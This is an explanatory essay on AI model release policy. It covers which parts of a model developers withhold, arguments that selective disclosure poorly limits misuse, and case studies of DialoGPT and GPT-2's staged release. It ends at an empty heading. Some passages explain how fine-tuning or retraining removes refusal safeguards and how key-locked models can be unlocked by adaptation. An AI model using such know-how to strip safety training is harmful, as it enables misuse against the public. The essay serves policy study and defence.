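# Selective disclosure of AI models: when withholding code, weights or documentation limits misuse, and when it does not

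## What can a developer withhold, and what does each part let others do?

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators are sets of computer files, and developers decide which files to share. Some developers publish everything, some publish nothing, and many fall in between. Selective disclosure means publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest to influence how people use it, usually to limit misuse such as fraud, disinformation, hacking or the making of biological weapons. OpenAI drew wide attention to the practice in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Shevlane (2022) discussed the practice under this name in *Structured Access* and considered it a weak control because the same technical information serves both good and bad uses.

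The idea slightly predates GPT-2. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, as biologists and computer security researchers already did, and share certain results only with organisations that met set criteria. A debate on "publication norms" followed, which led to a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations on how researchers, laboratories and conferences should weigh the harm a publication might do.

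### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. They contain whatever the model has learned. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a common vocabulary for the weights and related components, after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative (2026), a body that certifies open-source software licences. Deployment code runs the model. Training code prepares the data and trains the model, and includes the settings and the design of the network. Training data is the text, images or other material that the model learns from. Developers also write technical papers describing the method, and safety documentation reporting tests and known risks.

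A recipient may want to use a model, modify it, inspect it, or reproduce it exactly or approximately. The parts a developer can withhold differ in how much they help with these goals.

| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use, copy and modify the model; inspect its inner workings | Deployment code and computing power |
| Deployment code | Use the model | The weights and computing power |
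| Training code | Reproduce the model or train an altered version | Training data and a great deal of computing power |
| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from; help to reproduce it | For reproduction, training code and computing power |
| Description of the method | Understand the design; write new training code | Skilled engineers, data and computing power |
| Safety documentation | Judge the model's limits and risks at second hand | Trust in the developer's account, or a way to check it |

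Weights matter most for misuse, because whoever has them and enough computing power can run and change the model without asking anyone. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list what changes when weights become widely available. More people can use the model. They can adapt it more freely, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can remove the earlier training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to the developer. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary because until then a developer can still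 update safety filters, cut off a user or shut the whole system down.

Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the release of a part from the practical means to use it. The largest models need far more hardware than a home computer has, but users can lower that barrier by renting machines from a cloud company or going to a firm that hosts published models. Missing deployment code is often an even smaller obstacle. Weights can't run without it, but many models run on standard software, and an engineer may be able to replace what the developer withheld.

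Someone with both the training code and the training data can reproduce a model, which offers another way around its safeguards. Shevlane explains that a person who can rerun the training can also change it, by swapping the data or by editing the loss function (the score that training tries to lower) so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that an exact copy requires the complete original data, but a misuser usually needs only a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the purpose.

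A written description of a technique is less useful than code to someone who wants to use it quickly. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports that Google researchers published a paper on a technique for cloning styles in computer-generated art but released no code, because "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers". Readers could learn how the technique worked, but they had to write the program themselves.

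Some items on the list mainly help outsiders examine a model rather than build one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data as well as the weights to find where a model's biases come from. Researchers also need the data to check whether a good test score is real, because the training data may have included the test questions. Safety documentation also helps outsiders judge a model. Its standard form is the model card, which should cover intended uses, evaluation results, risks and the steps taken against them, according to White and colleagues (2024) in *The Model Openness Framework*. Developers are not entirely free to withhold this documentation. Zhang notes that a California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to share how they manage risk, and that the European Union's AI Act imposes its own documentation duties.

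Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that users may also extract information about one part of a model through their access to another. In a mild case that Solaiman describes, outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by using testing software from the research collective EleutherAI through OpenAI's own interface.

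### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged the ways of releasing a generative model along a gradient of six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use or examine any part, and the public may not even know that the system exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen but kept it at this level.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer releases the system in steps and studies possible harms in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
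3. Hosted access: the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through an app or website. The image generator Midjourney works this way.
4. Cloud or API access: other companies' software can send requests to the model through a programming interface (API), and some developers allow fine-tuning through it. GPT-3 started here.
5. Downloadable: users can copy the weights, while the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
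6. Fully open: everyone can download every part, as with EleutherAI's language model GPT-J.

Towards the open end, outside researchers can audit and study a system more easily, but the risks are harder for the developer to control. Zhang's boundary falls between the fourth and fifth levels.

Staged release does not fit neatly into this order because it describes a sequence of releases over time, staged by model size, group of users or form of access. Solaiman herself observes that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. Kapoor and colleagues treat change over time separately from the question of who may have which part. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to ranking models on any single scale. One model may have public weights and secret data, while another has thorough documentation and tight limits on use, and people would learn little about what they can do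 with either from a ranking of which is more open. They propose a matrix in which each part has its own degree of openness. Kembery and colleagues also consider who receives access and what they may do with it, so that a developer could, for example, let government testers fine-tune a model that the public can only chat with.

Structured access is Shevlane's term for a controlled interaction between a user and a model. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from modifying or reproducing it, which would let them escape those rules. Structured access usually takes the form of hosted or API access, and it requires some withholding, because a user who had the weights could ignore the rules. Selective disclosure gives people some of the information to use however they can, while structured access lets them use a tool held by someone else, who can change the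 terms later.

"Open weights" has a looser and a stricter sense. Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds code and data or the licence restricts use. The G7 ministers reserve "Open Weights AI" for models under a licence without such restrictions and call other models with available weights "Weights Available AI". Their "Open Source AI" also requires the training code, and the training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The looser sense is more useful for questions of misuse, because someone planning a crime has little reason to respect a licence.

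### Why developers withhold

Developers withhold parts of a model for reasons besides fear of misuse. Solaiman finds that they may withhold training code and technical details to protect themselves against competitors as well as misusers, and that privacy, consent and intellectual property are obstacles to publishing data. A company that trained a model on copyrighted books or personal records may face legal claims if it publishes them. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that they often leave out details others would need to replicate the work easily, frequently for practical and commercial reasons.

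From outside, these motives are hard to tell apart, because they often recommend the same act. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface partly for commercial reasons and partly, it said, because open release could help people mass-produce disinformation. Nobel and colleagues read OpenAI's closed models and Meta's release of its LLaMA weights alike as business strategies. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the mixture into a formula. A laboratory that looks after its own interest picks the release option with the highest value of

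U = π − χJ,

where π is the profit from that option, J is the total harm that follows from it (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. Suppose χ is close to zero. The laboratory then ignores nearly all the harm, yet it will still keep its weights private if selling hosted access earns more than giving them away. A laboratory with a high χ may do the same out of real concern. An observer sees the decision and can only guess at π and χ.

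Brundage and colleagues warned against using misuse as an excuse for withholding research when the real motive is competition. They proposed that those who restrict publication state their reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures and institutions for such decisions, so that a laboratory could not declare its own research too dangerous to share. Neither proposal would establish whether withholding a tool keeps it from criminals, because that does not depend on the developer's motives.

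### Control and delay

People who defend withholding may claim that it controls how others use a model, by giving them enough for the acceptable uses and too little for the harmful ones. Or they may claim that it delays others, who will all have something equivalent sooner or later. The two claims need separate evidence. Withholding gives control only if the model has some part whose absence blocks harm and leaves good uses possible. For delay to help, there must be a real interval before a substitute appears, and somebody must do something useful with it. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that a delay could make a substantial difference if it gave people time to build defences. Computer security has a similar practice, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software maker first and the public later.

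How long withholding delays misuse depends on the adversary. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. The sophisticated, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, have the means to find a substitute. They may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, turn to a comparable foreign model, or use distillation, which means training their own model on the withheld model's answers. Opportunistic adversaries act only if access is easy, and their number grows as access becomes cheaper. Brundage and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. They expected that limits on the spread of code would not fully succeed, partly because well-resourced actors could obtain it by espionage, but thought that responsible disclosure, together with more secure systems and better-informed policymakers, could reduce the risk from less capable actors.

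The same decision to withhold can therefore stop one person and only delay another. It stops a would-be fraudster who gives up when there is nothing to download, at least until someone else publishes a good enough model. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

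## Why is withholding information said to be a poor control on misuse?

A developer may publish only some parts of a model, hoping to allow good uses and block harmful ones. Shevlane argues that no choice of parts will do this reliably. He argues this briefly in *Structured Access* and more fully in his doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. The argument has four premises: a model is "how-to" information, no amount of such information enables only the good uses, a developer cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on.

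### The argument

Withholding works well for facts, because they can be disclosed separately. A government can publish its defence budget and keep the number of its nuclear warheads secret, and a patient can tell an employer about one illness and not another. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* gives the example of a sniffer dog, which lets police learn whether a bag contains drugs without seeing what else is in it. Weights and code are more like the blueprint of a weapon. People use them to do things, and the same files serve many purposes, some good and some bad.

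Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" at which a recipient knows enough for the good uses only. Withholding enough information to prevent the harmful uses also prevents the good ones, because anyone who can use the model can use it for anything. The thesis explains that the developer cannot cut out the harmful uses because they do not come from an identifiable part of the system. A language model, for example, uses the same ability to write spam as it does to write a poem.

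The remaining premises concern what happens after a release. A technology's effects are hard to predict before people use it, and they can change as other tools appear, so a developer who cannot take files back may be stuck with a mistake. Even a developer who chooses recipients carefully cannot be sure who else they will pass the files to. Both points are reasons to disclose less, so the claim that withholding is a poor control rests mostly on the missing sweet spot.

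Shevlane accepts that some facts about a model are of great value to society but little use for modifying or reproducing it, so he considers blanket secrecy usually unnecessary. For example, a developer could let academics test a private model's inner workings and publish what they learn in general terms. His argument applies to the parts that people need to run, change or rebuild a model.

### DialoGPT

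Shevlane illustrates the problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft researchers released in November 2019. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a model based on GPT-2's design and trained on 147 million conversational exchanges from Reddit. Judges who compared replies for relevance preferred the medium-sized version's 45% of the time and the human's 47%. The researchers published the weights and the training code but not the code that produces replies.

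A model of this kind calculates probabilities, and another program has to turn them into sentences. If x₁ to xₘ are the words of the conversation so far and xₘ₊₁ to x_N are the words of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is

p(reply | conversation) = p(xₘ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₘ) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token, which may be part of a word, given everything before it. The missing program, called a decoder, uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Without a decoder, the user of DialoGPT gets only probabilities rather than a written reply.

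Zhang and colleagues explained in a footnote that they could not yet release this code because the model occasionally produced toxic replies. In another footnote, they offered an invitation-only demonstration with toxicity controls. They had filtered offensive language out of the training data, but warned that the model might still agree with unethical or offensive statements. They were mainly worried about what the chatbot might say to ordinary users, so the case is an imperfect example of deliberate misuse. They also wrote that a major motive for the release was to let researchers study these problems. Researchers have to generate replies to study offensive ones, so withholding the code hindered the people the release was supposed to help.

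Withholding the decoder hindered use of the model only briefly. Decoders are routine software, and the paper described how the team's own method worked. On 6 January 2020, about two months after the release, Microsoft added a list of other people's decoders to the project's code repository. The project's web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), links to one that is ten lines long. By March 2020 the model was also available through Hugging Face's popular software library, and anyone could chat with it by writing a few lines of code. The repository still described Microsoft's own decoder as available by invitation only.

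Withholding the decoder stopped only people who did not look for another one, whatever their intentions. Anyone who did look had full use of the model, and anyone able to generate replies for research could also generate offensive ones. Microsoft pointed users to the substitutes and disclaimed responsibility for what they produced, so it may have cared more about distancing itself from the chatbot's replies than about preventing them.

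### Whom does difficulty deter?

Shevlane raises the objection that a missing file still deters some people, perhaps the less responsible ones. He allows that users determined enough to find the missing code may be more responsible on average, but he calls this a "very imprecise and insecure method" of control.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, explain more fully why difficulty might matter. Finished software that anyone can use for harm attracts people with few skills or weak motives, such as those who deceive others online for fun. Models and code that need further work are dangerous mainly when used by people with some technical ability. Many cases fall between these two. A criminal group may have to hire a programmer, reproduce a result from an incomplete description, remove safeguards, and fit the new tool into an existing scam.

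Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in a video in real time. Its inventors did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into a product that was easy to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely". By contrast, only people with technical skill could make good synthetic photographs of faces for more than a year, but then websites appeared that produced them instantly for anyone, including people who wanted pictures for fake accounts. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an "access ratchet" because it rarely reverses.

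Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who develop and use an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. One participant thought restrictions in the code would stop many people from making abusive pornography, because such people want the result and have little interest in how the program works, but that very good programmers would remove the restrictions. Another guessed that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose, to keep out people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. The project's leaders had decided against restrictions because they expected someone to copy the code and start an unrestricted version, whose users would no longer see the project's rules on ethical use. They preferred to refuse technical help to anyone making such pornography.

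These are the beliefs of people close to the problem, and nobody counted the would-be misusers who gave up. Widder and colleagues also point out that the hopeful participants assumed people with technical skill or expensive hardware have more scruples than others. The interviews give some reason to doubt this, because one project leader discussed the likelihood that somebody had used the software to try to influence an election.

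Withholding information stops people who lack the skill or persistence to work around it, and those traits are at best loosely related to their intentions. Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a model well and 20 want to misuse it, and that withholding a file stops half of the first group and three quarters of the second. The developer has stopped 15 misusers, but also 500 legitimate users. If the misuse is petty fraud, stopping 15 fraudsters may be worth that loss. If the misuse is making a biological weapon, the remaining five people may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and they are probably the most capable of the 20. Withholding information is therefore more useful against harms that grow with the number of people who commit them.

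Other people can also remove the friction. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps that put a simple interface on an image generator, which people, including minors, have used to make fake sexual images of others. They also note that code is largely unusable if it depends on software libraries available only inside one organisation. They see this as a benefit because it can stop malicious actors from reproducing a system, and as a drawback because it stops scientists too. Neither they nor Shevlane measure how many malicious actors or scientists a given obstacle stops, so the size of the effect is still an open question.

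### A missing part that is harder to replace

DialoGPT's decoder was unusually easy to replace, but a developer might instead withhold something with no ready substitute, such as a secret key. Shevlane's chapter lists several methods of training or encrypting a model so that it performs well only for someone who has the key. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the accuracy of such a model falls to near-random guessing without the key. The same paper reports that adapting a model to a new subject often undoes earlier locks of this kind and gives an attacker full access. It proposes a lock meant to survive adaptation.

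Even if nobody could use a model without the withheld information, anyone who received that information could use the model for any purpose. Withholding it would make the developer's choice of recipients more effective, but it would not allow a recipient's legitimate uses while blocking harmful ones.

Methods that gather a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject in one place challenge Shevlane more directly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add modules to a network and update each one selectively during training, so that it specialises in a subject such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. A developer can then delete the virology module to remove that ability. In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the most capable models, deletion weakened the targeted abilities and did little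 damage to the rest. The results were close to those of filtering the subject out of the training data.

Other researchers have tried variants of the idea. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves a set of weights for the dangerous subject, and reports that even unlabelled dangerous texts mostly changed the reserved weights during training. This is useful because labellers will always miss some dangerous texts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. During the procedure, dangerous texts update only a designated group of experts, while ordinary texts pass through only the remaining experts, whose existing dangerous knowledge decays. A developer could then delete the designated group.

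Shevlane wrote in his thesis that it is "not usually possible" to separate an AI system's good uses from its harmful ones. These methods divide the system by subject instead, which is often useful. Someone who wants help with tax forms or French homework loses nothing if the virology module is missing, so withholding it may limit misuse without taking away anything most people need. But a vaccine researcher needs the same knowledge as someone trying to make a pathogen. Roland and colleagues accept this and propose giving the module only to trusted users with a legitimate need.

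Another reply, made in Shevlane's chapter before this work, is that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to teach it an ability that the developer deliberately left out. The protection gained by withholding a module then depends on how hard it is to relearn what the module contained.

### Taking files back and passing them on

Most developers who publish weights cannot later delete or disable the copies on users' computers, though sellers of digital goods can sometimes undo a release. Shevlane recalls that Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers after finding that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because the Kindle's software allowed it, and readers could have saved the books somewhere else. A developer could in theory give a model a licence key that expires, but Shevlane expects such methods to be less secure than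 keeping the model on a server.

A more recent case supports him. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers. Eleven days later Microsoft announced on the project's page (*VibeVoice*, 2025) that it had removed the code because some people were using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Somebody had already saved the code and the models, and a notice on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, offers the backup to anyone.

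Withdrawing a released model still ends the official downloads, and it may put off people who would not trust or look for a stranger's copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the loss of control as "with respect to that copy", so the developer can still decide what to do with the next version. That does little to limit misuse if the first version was already dangerous enough.

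Vetting recipients is the obvious way to reduce the risk that people will pass files on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that only credentialed researchers should be able to download advanced models that exceed set safety thresholds but are valuable to science. The proposal is modelled on dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of biomedical data that researchers must apply to use. Shevlane's premise is only that the developer has no guarantee that recipients will keep the files private, and a small group may well do so. If each recipient independently has a 99% chance of keeping the weights private, the chance that all n recipients do so is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten people and 37% for a hundred.

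Solaiman reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. She calls gating (restricting access to approved people) unreliable as a technical mechanism when the model is downloadable, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they lend their login details or send the weights to someone else. She adds that gating still has some effect as a guardrail because it creates barriers to sharing the model. An outsider has to know someone who has a copy and persuade that person to break a rule. This may stop an opportunist, but the barrier is gone for everyone once one recipient posts the files publicly.

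*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the ease of copying as an argument against restriction in general. Restrictions on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s because people could copy the code, and the paper argues that weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The comparison fits weights already in circulation but fits unreleased weights less well, because a programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, whereas rebuilding a large model takes data and a great deal of computing power.

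### Partial and complete withholding

Shevlane's dilemma applies to partial disclosure, where the developer wants people to use the model but hopes to limit what they use it for. It doesn't apply when the developer withholds every part needed to run the model, because the recipient then knows too little to use it at all. That is enough for someone whose only aim is to prevent misuse. The four premises don't show that complete withholding fails, provided that nobody steals the files or builds an equivalent.

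Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would not misuse it. Shevlane observes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers had not shared many of the most capable recent models at all, which left their beneficial applications "on the table" and prevented outside researchers from gaining the understanding needed to make the models safe. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that restricting research can concentrate power in a few groups, and can cause public alarm by making an advance seem more threatening than it is. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a model that could help to kill many people than for a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

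Shevlane's remedy, structured access, is meant to avoid the choice by letting people use a model that stays on the developer's servers. This keeps the weights secret, but not necessarily the knowledge of how to make them. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights but published a paper about the model, along with research on how performance improves as models grow. Several Chinese research groups then built similar models. Shevlane concludes in his thesis that OpenAI had detailed control over the model but no control over the ideas behind it.

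## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, in four sizes, with the largest coming out 264 days after the announcement. Two students had published a model about as good 75 days before that final release. OpenAI used the delay to study how convincing GPT-2's text was and whether software could detect it, and several other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown.

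OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. For example, it wrote a news story about scientists who found unicorns in the Andes and invented a biologist from the University of La Paz for it. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts.

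OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). OpenAI published the smallest version of the model, a technical paper and the code for producing text. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

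OpenAI staged the release partly because it feared misuse. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane, who interviewed people on several sides of the dispute, that the decision was also symbolic, because staff wanted to change publication habits before much more dangerous models arrived. Staff had also noticed Google researchers describing the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting application of a similar model, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

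| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detection method |
| 20 August | 774 million | Report on the first six months; a standard agreement for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection model; a model card |

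OpenAI initially listed the three smaller GPT-2 models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It first called the plan a "staged release" in May.

### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI shared the larger models with four outside research groups under a legal agreement. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's text could fool people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

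In August, OpenAI reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person generated the samples and chose which ones to show readers. The 72% therefore reflects the combined work of a person and a model, and readers might have found unselected text less credible.

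Cornell also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model in November. But the 774-million model, released in August, had already raised the score by 0.65 points, more than three times as much. OpenAI released that model even as it said that research on credibility had made it more cautious about releasing language models. The scores also measure only how believable people found the text, and a propagandist's success depends on much else, including whether people read it.

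The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and found that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any had done so or that it would help them much.

OpenAI built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95% of the generated text. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use alone, and had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. Accuracy must be this high because people write most of the text online. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human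 ones, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written posts and only ten human ones.

OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that training a detector on such text made the detector more reliable. Outsiders could do some of this work without the largest model's weights, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May. But they could not test detectors against an adversary who changed the sampling method, or who fine-tuned the model to evade detection.

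OpenAI also looked for real misuse. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. The research effort was small relative to the question. In April one member of OpenAI's policy team had warned a colleague that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" on the research needed to make good decisions.

### The reproductions

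The delay depended on other people's cooperation, because OpenAI had built GPT-2 with familiar methods and public text. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing it at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many laboratories could afford. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model comparable to GPT-2, in late May, after about two months' work. They trained it on news articles to study fake news, and a user could steer it with a headline and a web address. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published the smaller generators, the training code and models for detecting machine-written news, but at first gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers,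 checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. In September the team released the largest version to everyone, arguing that similar models were already public.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish his version. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing power worth around $43,000, which Google gave him free. He said OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed. OpenAI's policy staff explained their concerns to him but did not quite change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then persuaded him to withhold his model by arguing that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous but that a habit of caution would matter for later models. Leahy's version turned out to be considerably worse than OpenAI's.

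On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, announced a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was generally slightly higher than that of the largest GPT-2 but lower than that of the second largest. The project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought, however, that someone willing to train a single model for more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

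Google rents out its own AI chips and, according to Gokaslan, was generous because it wanted researchers to publish work that used them. NVIDIA, which sells competing chips, trained a much larger model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users could direct more easily than GPT-2.

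Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen's model appeared after a little over six months, so for the last 75 days OpenAI was withholding a model that had a public substitute. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its plan even after others released larger models because it wanted to provide a test case of the whole process. The senior staff member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last version.

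### Model size as a control

OpenAI held back the larger versions because it expected the smaller ones to be less useful for harmful purposes, such as writing convincing fake news. Shevlane objects that the smaller models were worse in general, so size was a "very imprecise" way to control what people did with them. OpenAI wrote in May that the 355-million-parameter model produced coherent text less easily than the largest, which made it less useful for both spam and writing assistants. Shevlane therefore classes the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

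Size was also an unreliable guide to danger. Grover wrote better fake news than GPT-2 because its makers had trained it for that purpose, but a rule that allowed everyone to publish models up to a certain size would have treated the two alike. For some harmful uses, GPT-2 added little to what existing models could do. Governments could use language models to search and classify people's messages, but GPT-2 was at best slightly better at such tasks than BERT, a model Google had already released.

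Releasing by size makes more sense as a way to learn before doing something irreversible. OpenAI could watch what people did with a weak model before it published a stronger one. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people discover a technology's effects on society only after it has spread too far to undo. The approach works only if trouble with the strong model would show up in some form with the weak one, but OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. A few months of little apparent misuse of the 124-million-parameter model were therefore limited evidence about the largest model.

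### Publicity or precedent?

Many AI researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking attention. It had briefed journalists in advance, and some researchers complained that reporters could try the model before scientists. Others considered the advance too small to justify alarm. GPT-2 had lowered the best perplexity on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher mocked the idea that this 0.8 improvement made it dangerous. Shevlane argues that any laboratory in OpenAI's position faces a difficulty, because warning that a new model is dangerously capable also promotes it.

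The press made OpenAI's warning sound more certain than it was. In February 2019, OpenAI had written of "concerns" and called its decision an experiment. When the last version came out, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The digital rights group EFF took no position on the decision to withhold the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting the claim.

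The charge that OpenAI hindered research is better supported. Zellers told Shevlane that his group had asked for access and received only a demonstration of a smaller model, without the weights or any way to change how it chose words. The group wanted to test other ways of choosing words, because OpenAI's simple method left patterns that a detector could easily find, so they built their own model, Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 and did not get access. By refusing researchers access, OpenAI gave them a reason to build the substitutes that undermined its delay.

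OpenAI also had defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) instead made a case for release because its author thought that side had received too little careful attention, but it did not claim that OpenAI had been wrong.

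The best evidence that OpenAI set a precedent is that two other companies clearly followed it. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought they exaggerated the risk of fake news. NVIDIA and Microsoft also withheld the weights of large language models in the following months, but the evidence that GPT-2 was the reason comes mainly from a member of OpenAI, who had an interest in believing it. Commey now treats GPT-2 as the standard example of using time as a policy instrument.

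Setting this precedent probably did little harm to most people, who had a free model from the first day and better ones in May and August. It did more harm to researchers who needed the largest version. Nobody seems to have measured how much research was lost or how much habits changed, so the two sides could agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether the experiment was worthwhile.

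The lack of observed misuse does not decide the matter. It is what one would expect if GPT-2 was never much use to criminals, as the critics thought. But it is also what one would expect if the delay worked, or if misuse happened and nobody noticed. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they wrote, and a successful fake review or phishing message looks like a real one. If m is the probability that someone misused the model and d is the probability that OpenAI would notice, then the chance of observing no misuse is

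1 − md.

If misuse was as likely as not (m = 0.5) but OpenAI would have noticed it only one time in ten (d = 0.1), the chance of OpenAI seeing no misuse was 95%, compared with 100% for a harmless model. Because these chances are almost equal, seeing no misuse gives little reason to prefer either case. OpenAI conceded in November that it could not be aware of every threat.

Even perfect monitoring could not have shown what the delay prevented, because that depends on what people would have done with the largest model if OpenAI had released it in February. The 75 days after Gokaslan and Cohen's release come closest to a test of this, because anyone could then download a model nearly equal to the largest GPT-2. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in that period either, which slightly favours the critics. But the period was short, and it began after six months of publicity about machine-written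 text.

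## Does it help to withhold code, methods or documentation?

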